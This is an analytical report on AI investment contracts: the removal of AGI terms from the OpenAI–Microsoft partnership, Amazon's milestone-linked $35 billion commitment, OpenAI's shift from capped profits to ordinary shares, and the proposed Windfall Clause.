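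The companies replaced these terms on 27 April. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that this was at least their third revision since the start of 2025. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

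| Right or duty | Before October 2025 | October 2025, confirmed in February 2026 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to new models | Depended on AGI | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive position | Reportedly ended at "sufficient AGI" | Ended at AGI | Gone |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | No AGI term reported | Ended at verified AGI or after 2030 | Not mentioned |
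| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | No AGI term reported | Ended at verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI builds |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Reportedly barred through 2030 | Allowed, with computing limits before AGI if it used OpenAI's technology | Limits not mentioned |

In return for giving up its exclusive position, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products that it resells on its cloud (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI gained the cap on its own revenue-sharing payments. The companies did not publish the cap's size, but The Information reported a figure of $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure (Palyekar, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026).

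At 20% of revenue, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of sales. According to The Information, OpenAI might have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030 without a cap if it met its long-term revenue goals, so the cap would save it $97 billion. If its sales over that period came to only $150 billion, it would owe $30 billion and the cap would save it nothing.

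The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted terms it could explain to new shareholders. Palyekar reports that the cap could help OpenAI make a stronger case to investors before a public offering. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) calculates that without the cap, OpenAI could not bring in more cash than it spends before its infrastructure bills peak. PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028.

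Nobody can work out from these figures what the AGI terms were worth, because the companies changed exclusivity, two revenue shares and the AGI terms in one negotiation, and either may have accepted a poor deal on one to get a good deal on another. Microsoft also had less to lose from a finding of AGI by then, because it had begun to build its own models. If such a finding would have cost it $20 billion instead of $100 billion in the invented example, avoiding a 30% chance of one would have been worth only $6 billion.

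### What the April announcement leaves open

The announcement of 27 April does not contain the term AGI. Willison infers the end of the clause from the announcement's phrase about technology progress, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. The inference is sound for the revenue share, the only thing the phrase describes. Exclusivity has ended, so it cannot depend on AGI either, and the licence to models has had a fixed end date since October.

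The main uncertainty is whether, and on what terms, Microsoft still has access to OpenAI's research methods. The April licence covers technology "for models and products", the same words the companies used in October for the rights that did not include research. Microsoft's access to those methods may therefore have ended in April, or it may continue through 2030 regardless of any finding of AGI. The October term may also survive unchanged, in which case a finding of AGI would still end that access and the expert panel would still have a role. Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger counts against this last possibility, but he was answering a reporter's question, and the contract itself would be stronger evidence.

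The companies also did not mention the computing limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology, which were to apply until OpenAI declared AGI. If the limits survive and OpenAI no longer has a reason to formally declare AGI, they could last as long as the contract. The companies did not repeat the condition about safety guardrails on models built after AGI or mention the $250 billion of Azure purchases either.

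Even the ordinary commercial terms are unclear in places. OpenAI's products will "ship first on Azure", which could mean a day or a year before they ship elsewhere. The exception applies if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. Read literally, it does not apply if Microsoft could support a product but declines to, though the companies presumably did not mean to let Microsoft delay a launch that way. PitchBook notes that the terms after 2030 are undisclosed.

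The full contract may eventually resolve some of these questions. Companies that list their shares in the United States normally have to publish their most important contracts, though they can black out some passages. OpenAI filed its first listing papers confidentially in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), so that filing did not make the terms public.

Malik's late-July article, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026), is almost certainly a late account of the April amendment. Malik writes that the companies had revised their partnership "again", which can suggest another change to the contract, but gives no new term and no date for a new agreement. The terms in the article are the April ones: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, sales through any cloud, launches on Azure first, capped payments through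 2030 and no more revenue share from Microsoft.

### A sensible swap or a lost safeguard

One argument for using fixed dates is that they make a contract easier to value. Suppose a contract pays $10 billion a year for five years, stopping if AGI arrives. An investor who sees a 5% chance of AGI each year, before that year's payment, will expect about $43 billion in total. One who sees a 15% chance will expect about $31.5 billion. Their estimates differ by more than $11 billion, and auditing the company can't show which investor is right. If the payments run for five years regardless of AGI, both investors will expect $50 billion, provided that the company can pay.

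Fixed dates also remove the incentive to reach a convenient finding about AGI. OpenAI can now publish a scale of AI ability, or announce that it has built AGI, without affecting what it owes Microsoft. Removing this source of pressure should make statements to researchers and the public more honest. Microsoft can plan its products around 2032 and has several years to build replacements for OpenAI's technology. According to Dellinger, Suleyman told The Verge that Microsoft could not remain "structurally dependent on a third party" in the long term.

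A fixed date still leaves OpenAI with bargaining power. As 2032 approaches, Microsoft will again face losing technology that its products may rely on, and OpenAI will be able to ask a high price for an extension. But this time both companies know when that will happen. They also chose the date without knowing what AI could do by then, so Microsoft could hold a licence to AGI for years or lose its licence before AGI exists.

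The less favourable reading starts from the clause's original purpose, which The Decoder describes as keeping a world-changing technology from ending up solely in the hands of one profit-driven company. In 2019 the board of a nonprofit could keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence, but by 2026 it had no reported right to do so. The companies removed this power in a private negotiation about revenue and cloud services, where the public, for whose benefit OpenAI had said it was building AGI, was not represented.

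Much of that loss came in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI. By April 2026 the remaining AGI terms mostly governed who could sell OpenAI's products and how long OpenAI would share its revenue, and the public had little stake in either. Ending Microsoft's exclusive licence may even have helped a little, since OpenAI can now license its technology to others, but a model held by several large companies is still not under public control.

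The clause was also a weaker safeguard than its stated purpose required. It let OpenAI's board withhold AGI from Microsoft but did not oblige the board to do so, and OpenAI could still have sold the system for its own profit. Declaring AGI would have brought OpenAI a large commercial gain, so outsiders could not have been sure whether a declaration was meant to protect the public or to win a negotiation.

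On balance, the companies were right to take AGI out of the payment terms, but they could have kept a safeguard in a different form. A contract can let the developer withhold any model that independent reviewers judge too dangerous to hand over, whether or not anyone calls it AGI, while all payments continue. The developer would then gain much less from withholding a model, and the reviewers would assess a particular danger, which is easier to test for than general intelligence.

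## Tying an investment to a milestone: Amazon's $35 billion

Two months before OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their payment terms, OpenAI signed a deal under which Amazon could be required to invest $35 billion when OpenAI reached a milestone. Several outlets reported that the milestone was AGI. Amazon filed the contract with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, but blacked out the milestone's definition. Amazon has since invested the full $35 billion, apparently by choice.

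### Why investors pay in stages

An investor who pays in tranches, or instalments, can stop if the work goes badly. Suppose a lab needs $100 million for a project that has a 40% chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails. An investor who pays everything at the start has a 60% chance of losing $100 million, an average loss of $60 million. If the investor pays $30 million at the start and the rest only after a successful test, the average loss drops to $18 million. The lab can show the promise of later money to suppliers and lenders, but if it narrowly misses the test, it loses that money when it most needs it.

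An investor can have a right or a duty to make the later payment. An investor with a right to buy shares at a fixed price will use it only if the shares are worth more than that, while one with a duty has to buy them even if they are worth less. Amazon had both, at about $687.69 a share ($35 billion divided by roughly 50.9 million shares). The table shows what each arrangement would be worth to Amazon if the shares' value rose or fell by 20%.

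| Amazon's position | Shares worth $42 billion | Shares worth $28 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A right to buy, but no duty | Buys and gains $7 billion | Does not buy, and loses nothing |
| A duty to buy if a trigger occurs, but no right | Gains $7 billion only if the trigger occurs | Loses $7 billion only if the trigger occurs |
| Both, as in the actual deal | Buys and gains $7 billion | Loses $7 billion only if a trigger occurs |

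The right also protected Amazon against delay, because Amazon could have bought the shares even if OpenAI had put off reaching the milestone. OpenAI might have done that if its value had risen sharply, since it would have been reluctant to sell shares at the February price.

### The terms of the letter

Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of preferred shares on 31 March 2026, subject to closing conditions, and promised the other $35 billion in a separate letter, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is dated 27 February and provides three routes to payment.

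| Route | Who starts it | How much Amazon buys | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's choice | Amazon, by written notice | Any part of the remaining shares | The sixth business day after its notice, though OpenAI may delay for regulatory reasons |
| "Mandatory Funding Event" | OpenAI, by notice within two business days of the event | All the remaining shares | Five business days after receiving the notice |
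| Public listing | OpenAI, by notice at least six weeks before the expected listing | All the remaining shares | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later |

The milestone is the Mandatory Funding Event, but the public copy replaces its definition with three asterisks in brackets. Amazon also redacted some words at the end of the sentence that obliges it to buy the shares, so the obligation may have a further limit.

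OpenAI was to tell Amazon when the milestone had occurred. For each day the notice was late, Amazon would get an extra day to pay. Before each payment, OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief also had to certify that OpenAI's statements about itself were accurate and that it had complied with the contracts, but not that the milestone had occurred. The visible text provides no independent panel and no procedure for Amazon to dispute the claim, though the hidden definition may. If it doesn't, Amazon would have had about a week to decide whether to pay $35 billion or go to court.

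The listing trigger is easier to follow, although Amazon's summary and the contract differ slightly. According to the summary, Amazon becomes obliged to invest when OpenAI completes a listing, but under the letter's timetable it would normally pay earlier. Suppose OpenAI gives notice six weeks before its expected listing and files its registration statement publicly two weeks later. Amazon's money is due four weeks after the notice, two weeks before the shares are expected to start trading.

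Even if one of the triggers occurred, OpenAI still had to satisfy a list of closing conditions before Amazon would pay. It could not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself, and regulators had to have given any approvals the purchase needed. Amazon blacked out two conditions about the companies' commercial agreements, along with the definition of a "Specified Event", which would delay payment for as long as it lasted. An outsider who learned the milestone would therefore still not know everything that could stop the payment.

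Amazon could waive these conditions, which made its right to invest more valuable. If another company had agreed to buy OpenAI at twice the February price, Amazon could have bought its remaining shares before the sale closed and roughly doubled its money. If OpenAI had gone bankrupt, Amazon could have kept its $35 billion.

The commitment was to expire on 31 December 2028 if Amazon had not paid by then. It would end sooner if the companies' joint collaboration agreement ended, or if a Specified Event began before a listing and was still going on a year after it. The collaboration agreement covers services that Amazon offers through AWS using OpenAI's models. GeekWire points out that the agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how either side could end it. A commercial dispute over cloud services could therefore have cost OpenAI the $35 billion, even if its research was going well.

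On the same day, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion cloud contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years. It also committed to using about two gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, according to Amazon's press release. Much of Amazon's investment could thus come back to it as payment for computing, as Kahn had suggested would happen with Microsoft's first billion in 2019.

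If one side broke its promise, the other could ask a court to order it to complete the purchase or sale. The letter limits money claims to the unpaid part of the commitment, except for intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could not claim lost profits. The formal buyer was a subsidiary, so the parent company guaranteed the payments. Disputes would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without a jury. Expiry would not cancel a claim for an earlier wilful and material breach, so neither side could escape liability for one by stalling until 2029.

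### Was the hidden milestone AGI?

The claim began with a report in The Information while the companies were still negotiating. Three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives said that the $35 billion "could hinge on" OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. After the companies signed, some writers dropped "could". James, in Tom's Hardware, described the trigger as "an IPO [initial public offering] or AGI breakthrough". Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI had to achieve AGI.

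Amazon's filings do not mention AGI. The 8-K refers only to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", in the plural, so the investment may have depended on OpenAI meeting all of several milestones or any one of them. One could have been AGI and another a sales target.

Altman seemed to deny the claim on the day of the announcement. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC, and GeekWire took this as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But his words describe a contract like Microsoft's, in which the investor's rights would end at AGI. If the Amazon milestone was AGI, reaching it would have made the $35 billion due without ending the cloud agreement, so Altman's statement would still have been true. He may have been speaking loosely and meant that OpenAI no longer signed AGI clauses of any kind. GeekWire does not quote him saying that no payment depended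 on AGI, which would have settled the question.

The best evidence for an AGI milestone is that The Information's sources were right about the $15 billion first payment, the $35 billion balance, the listing trigger and OpenAI's $730 billion valuation before the new money. They evidently knew the negotiations well, but the companies could have changed the milestone before signing, or a source may have used "AGI" as shorthand for a narrower technical target.

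The timetable gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI had to report the event within two business days of its "occurrence", which suits something with a clear date, such as a test result or a quarter's sales. AGI has no such date unless the contract uses the day somebody declares that it has arrived. The companies' announcement also said the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Few investors in February 2026 would have counted on AGI within months, though the companies may have been thinking of a stock market listing.

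The parties probably discussed an AGI milestone at some point, but it is unknown whether the signed letter includes it. The Amazon deal can therefore serve as a model only for the terms surrounding an AGI investment clause.

### What Amazon paid, and why

Amazon paid the first $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It paid another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, as it disclosed in its quarterly filing of 31 July. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports these figures and, citing The Information, adds that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon did not explain the final payment. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese summary of the filing, gives the same amounts and mentions no milestone. It adds that Amazon's preferred shares will become ordinary shares if OpenAI goes public, and that Amazon expects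 to be barred from selling them for a period afterwards.

By then, OpenAI had taken a first step towards a listing. On 8 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The confidential filing could not have forced Amazon to pay, because under the letter OpenAI also had to send a listing notice, and no payment was due until five business days after it had filed the statement publicly.

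The size of the second-quarter payment, $13.7 billion of the $35 billion, also suggests that Amazon chose to make it. Both mandatory triggers required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, and only the voluntary route let it choose to buy some of them. However, the letter allows a partial purchase when the law permits Amazon to buy only some of the shares, and the blacked-out words might contain another exception. The final $21.3 billion covered the rest, so its size alone does not show whether Amazon had to pay it.

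Press reporting supports the explanation that Amazon paid the whole sum voluntarily. Zhang's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* relays a Financial Times report of 1 August that neither trigger had occurred and that Amazon chose to pay early. People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership. If this is right, the uncertainty that mattered most to Amazon was about Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, and the April amendment removed it.

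An investor with a right to buy shares that lasts until the end of 2028 can usually do better by waiting than by paying early, because it may learn something that changes its mind. Amazon's letter made waiting even safer. If OpenAI later sold shares at a price low enough to improve the conversion terms of its existing preferred shares, the shares Amazon had not yet bought would get the same improvement.

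Amazon may have decided that OpenAI would list soon and that Amazon would then have to pay anyway. It also had a commercial reason to keep a very large cloud customer well funded. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC in February that he expected OpenAI to be "one of the very big winners", according to Amazon. These reasons are guesses, but they show why the trigger did not reliably predict when the money would arrive. James had written that the investment would stay at $15 billion until OpenAI listed or achieved AGI. By the end of July it had reached $50 billion, although neither had happened, according to the Financial Times.

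### What drug and device companies have learned

Companies that buy drug developers often split the price similarly, paying part when the deal closes and the rest if the drug passes a trial, wins a regulator's approval or reaches a sales target. These deals have led to lawsuits over whether a company tried hard enough to reach a technical goal, several of them in the court that would have heard a dispute over Amazon's letter.

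*Himawan v. Cephalon* (2024) concerned the drug reslizumab. Cephalon bought the drug's developer, Ception Therapeutics, in 2010 for $250 million and promised up to $400 million more if the drug reached certain goals. One possible use was to treat an inflammatory disease of the oesophagus. In a trial, the drug reduced the white blood cells associated with the disease but did not relieve symptoms better than a placebo, and the company eventually abandoned that use. The sellers sued for the payment tied to it.

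The contract required "commercially reasonable" efforts, measured by what companies with similar resources and expertise would do, so the sellers had to prove that such companies would have continued after the disappointing trial. The judge found that they had not proved this, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling.

The sellers did much better in *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024). Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion, with up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products met regulatory and sales milestones. It promised to put as much effort into the robots as into its own priority devices. It then made Auris's main robot compete against one of its own and later combined the two projects, which set the work back. The judge awarded the sellers more than $1 billion.

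In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of that judgment but reversed one part and sent the damages back for recalculation. That part concerned a milestone that required a specific type of approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. The FDA later required a different procedure for the robot. The trial judge had ruled that Johnson & Johnson had an implied duty to pursue approval under the new procedure, but the Supreme Court would not add that duty because the parties could have foreseen the problem and written a term for it.

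The different standards of effort help explain the results. The sellers in the Johnson & Johnson case could use the company's own documents to show that it had treated the robot worse than its priority devices, while the sellers in the Cephalon case had to prove what other companies would have done. An investor who wants a lab to pursue a milestone should therefore specify the budget, staff or computing power that the lab must commit, or name an internal project to compare it with. In the letter's visible text, OpenAI does not promise to work towards the Mandatory Funding Event.

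The parties should also agree on which records the lab must keep, such as dated test results, the exact version of each model and the reasons for any decision to stop work. These records would help an honest lab as much as its investor. Cephalon could cite a trial result to explain why it had given up, but an AI lab that changes its models every few weeks may be unable to reconstruct what an old model could do without them.

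The FDA problem has a close equivalent in AI. A contract might release $1 billion when a model scores 85% on a named test, but the organisation that runs the test might retire it first. On the reasoning in the Johnson & Johnson case, a court could well refuse to substitute the next version. The contract should specify a replacement or appoint someone to choose one.

In these acquisitions, the buyer controlled the research and owed the money, so it could save money by trying less hard. In Amazon's deal, OpenAI controlled the research and would receive the money, so Amazon had more reason to fear a premature claim of success than a lack of effort. Drug companies also have a regulator that issues an approval on a known date, whereas an AI investor has to find someone to decide whether and when the milestone was met.

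### The case for secrecy and its cost

Both companies had ordinary reasons to hide the milestone. A technical target could show competitors what OpenAI was working on and how soon it expected results. Other labs could also use the terms to bargain with Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic too. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had another reason to hide it. Its contract with Microsoft still had AGI terms in February, and a second definition of AGI, published in the Amazon contract, could have become evidence in a dispute over the first.

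The SEC allows a company to leave out parts of a contract that are confidential and "not material", and Amazon printed that phrase at the top of the letter. Information is material, broadly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $27.5 billion for the second quarter, and the undisclosed event could have obliged it to spend $35 billion within about a week. The definition of that event therefore seems important. Amazon could reply that its shareholders knew the maximum sum and the expiry date, and that a company of its size could afford to pay at any time.

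That reply is somewhat convincing in the case of Amazon's shareholders, but they still could not estimate how likely the payment was or judge whether their company had agreed to a sensible test. OpenAI's other investors had more at stake, because the milestone could decide whether OpenAI received $35 billion. They may have had to rely on whatever OpenAI told them privately.

When a lab announces a milestone, the public should know whether the lab stands to receive $35 billion as a result. The companies could have disclosed whether the milestone was technical or financial, and who would verify it, without revealing the target itself. Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Amazon had already paid in full by then, so his remark could not have released any of the $35 billion. If Amazon had not yet paid, nobody outside the two companies could have ruled out that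 his remark would release the money.

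## Deciding who gets the money if AGI arrives

Amazon's $50 billion bought shares in OpenAI, which no longer caps what its investors can earn. Before OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025, it promised its nonprofit all returns above a set limit and gave investors no control over AGI itself.

### The profit cap and the control of AGI

In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later investors to get lower caps as the research progressed. Microsoft's cap was about seven times its investment.

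The first round raised over $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), so those investors could have received more than $10 billion between them. At the time, OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion in total to build AGI. If it had raised all of that with returns capped at an average of ten times the investment, investors would have taken the first $100 billion of profit.

A cap that high makes no difference to most businesses. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that when a lawyer asked Musk at the 2026 trial whether capped profits were compatible with OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, he said it depended on how high the cap was. With a "super high" cap, he said, OpenAI was "really a for-profit". But OpenAI grew so fast that even 100 times was within reach. The online forum thread *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* calculates that if the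 company was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would already have brought the first investors to their cap, at least on paper.

The cap determined only how money was divided, and a separate commitment covered control of AGI. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, Altman said that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by legal campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, quotes this line and adds that because Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, OpenAI could have chosen not to sell AGI at all if that was best for humanity.

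This commitment could have cost investors more than the cap would have. Suppose their cap was $100 billion and AGI would have earned them $80 billion. The nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but its board could have offered AGI free to the world's hospitals and schools, and the investors would then have earned nothing from it. OpenAI also warned them that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* reproduces a passage that quotes both this warning and Altman's view that the wealth AGI might capture was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

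### What replaced them in October 2025

The restructuring removed the caps and gave every owner ordinary shares, which rise in value with the company. OpenAI puts the Foundation's holding at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. Staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. Not For Private Gain describes the condition as a tenfold rise within 15 years, but OpenAI describes it as a rise measured at the end of that period. If the price reached twelve times its starting level by 2033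 but fell to nine times by 2040, the Foundation would get extra shares under the first description but not the second.

OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation could get from the warrant. It says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. The warrant's size is hard to infer from this, because Microsoft's initial stake was only about one percentage point larger than the Foundation's.

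Not For Private Gain compared the old and new structures and found that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI once it was developed. The Foundation still appoints the directors of the business and can block a release on safety grounds, but it has no separate right to keep a safe and profitable AGI off the market on the grounds that the benefits would go to too few people. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-signed the statement and had campaigned against OpenAI's first proposal, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded that November, that the new terms were better than that proposal but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The finding about AGI does not depend on his opinion, because Microsoft's licence now explicitly covers models built after AGI.

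OpenAI's case for the change was mainly about raising money. In December 2024 it wrote that rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called computing power the biggest bottleneck. At an event summarised by OpenAI (2025), he said that removing that bottleneck could decide whether the company drove the technology or was "just one of the companies doing so".

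SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, provides some evidence for this. It made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). SoftBank therefore wanted a new structure, but it may have objected to the cap, to the nonprofit's control of AGI, or to both. The cap had not stopped OpenAI from raising billions from Microsoft.

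OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would be richer, and sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly had a stake of about 2%, as well as its claim on profits above the caps. At a company valuation of $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion, compared with $130 billion for the new stake. Whether the nonprofit gained overall depends on how much its claim on profits above the caps was worth.

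### The two structures compared

In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, investors put $10 billion into a lab and accept a cap of ten times their money, or $100 billion. The nonprofit gets anything above that. Under the alternative, the nonprofit owns 26% of the shares and gets 26% of every payment from the first dollar.

| Total the lab pays out | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Nonprofit's money with 26% of the shares |
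|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $120 billion | $20 billion | $31.2 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $300 billion | $200 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

If the total is D billion dollars, the nonprofit gets (D − 100) billion under the cap and (0.26 × D) billion with shares. The two amounts are equal when D is 100 ÷ 0.74, or a total of about $135 billion. The nonprofit does better with shares until the total reaches that level, after which the cap gives it more, by an extra 74 cents for every additional dollar.

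The cap can be worth more to the nonprofit even if a huge payout is unlikely. Suppose the lab will pay out either $100 billion or $1 trillion. The cap gives the nonprofit a higher expected payout if the chance of the larger sum is above about 4%. OpenAI's stated aim is to build a technology that would transform the economy, so its board could hardly have put the chance much lower than that.

OpenAI could reply that the lab's total payout depends on its structure. A capped lab that cannot raise enough money might fall behind and pay out only $120 billion, leaving the nonprofit with $20 billion. If ordinary shares let the same lab reach $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion. But if the capped lab would have reached $1 trillion anyway, ordinary shares would have to raise the total to about $3.5 trillion to leave the nonprofit equally well off. Disagreements about the restructuring are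 therefore often about how well OpenAI could have competed with its caps in place, which nobody can now observe.

The passage that Mowshowitz reproduces includes an estimate for an extreme case in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. At the October 2025 percentages, Microsoft's share would be about $8.3 trillion and the Foundation's about $8 trillion. Mowshowitz comments that nobody can base a valuation on such a projection, but the cap was meant for this kind of outcome.

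The invented example leaves out several things that affect the real comparison, including dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to other people. If new investors end up with 20% of the lab, the nonprofit's 26% becomes 20.8%, and its $260 billion becomes $208 billion. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but has not made clear whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones. New shares would reduce a 26% holding to 24.7%. If the Foundation had to supply the whole 5% from its own shares, its holding would drop to 21%.

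The warrant helps the Foundation, but it could hardly close the largest gaps. In the $1 trillion case, the extra shares would have to raise the Foundation's holding from 26% to 90% to match the cap. Whitmer thought the warrant was unlikely to be embarrassingly small, because the Delaware attorney general had reportedly hired financial advisers to check the deal, but he doubted it was large enough to replace the caps.

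The caps had also changed. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a 2023 report in The Economist that a new rule would let the 100-times cap rise. Microsoft's cap was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the $100 billion cap in the example would reach about $249 billion after five years, leaving the nonprofit $751 billion of a $1 trillion payout instead of $900 billion. After thirteen years the cap would exceed $1 trillion and the nonprofit would get nothing. The old structure may therefore have been worth much less to the public by 2025 than its 2019 description suggests. OpenAI has never published the full history of its caps, so outsiders cannot work out what the nonprofit gave up.

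The Foundation can sell shares and spend the money now, whereas under a cap the nonprofit has to wait until investors have received their maximum. The post *$1 billion is not enough* argues that charitable money will matter less once AI has made the world much richer, so the Foundation should be spending tens of billions of dollars a year. So far the Foundation has made little use of its early access to money. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain calculated in September that this was less than 1% of a holding then worth close to $200 billion. Under the rule for private foundations, which have to spend about 5% a year, it would have had to spend roughly $10 billion.

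### A promise that any company could make

A profit cap has to be part of a company's ownership from the start, or investors will have to give something up later. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract that avoids this by leaving ownership alone. An AI company would promise to donate part of any profit above a set fraction of the world's total economic output. OpenAI helped fund the paper.

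The trigger is an amount of profit, so nobody has to decide whether a system counts as AGI. The threshold rises with the world economy, so inflation and ordinary growth do not set it off. The payment works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The table uses the report's example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

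| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | None | 50% | Nothing |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The clause would require the company to give away just under 10% of a $5 trillion profit, but only $7.32 billion of a $1 trillion profit in the same year. These terms are much milder than those OpenAI's investors have had. If the company paid out the whole $5 trillion, a 26% shareholder would be entitled to $1.3 trillion.

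O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned 1% of world output in a year. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06%, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing business in the second slice. The threshold is deliberately high, because a promise that will probably never cost anything is easier to sign. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, estimated the cost to a company with a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060. It put that cost at about $649 million in 2019, using a discount rate of 10% a year. Repeating the calculation from the stated assumptions gives nearer $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

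The low expected cost also helps directors justify signing the clause legally. American directors have to act in their company's interests, but courts give them wide freedom to make charitable gifts, and courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. The 2019 paper compares the clause with stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them. Directors can argue that the clause's expected cost is low only while a windfall looks unlikely, so the proposal depends on companies committing early. A company that expects to owe hundreds of billions within a few years would find it hard to justify signing.

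### Whether the promise would hold

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any contract could survive the incentive to escape it. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company with annual profits of $11 trillion that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid one year's payment. The $10 trillion figure is too high for the clause as proposed. With world output at $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, so spending more than that to avoid paying would make no sense.

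His argument still works with the smaller number. Somebody has to draft the clause years in advance on an ordinary budget, perhaps $10 million, and it then has to withstand a search for loopholes worth trillions. Leike looked for lawsuits in which one side had outspent the other by more than 1,000 to 1 and was unsure whether any existed. One reply in the same discussion was that extra legal spending helps less and less, and that once both sides have excellent lawyers, the result depends mostly on the evidence and the judge.

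O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the recipient's legal costs and giving the recipient access to any AI that would help the company in court. These terms would make a lawsuit fairer, but O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the company could still bribe officials or persuade a legislature to cancel the debt.

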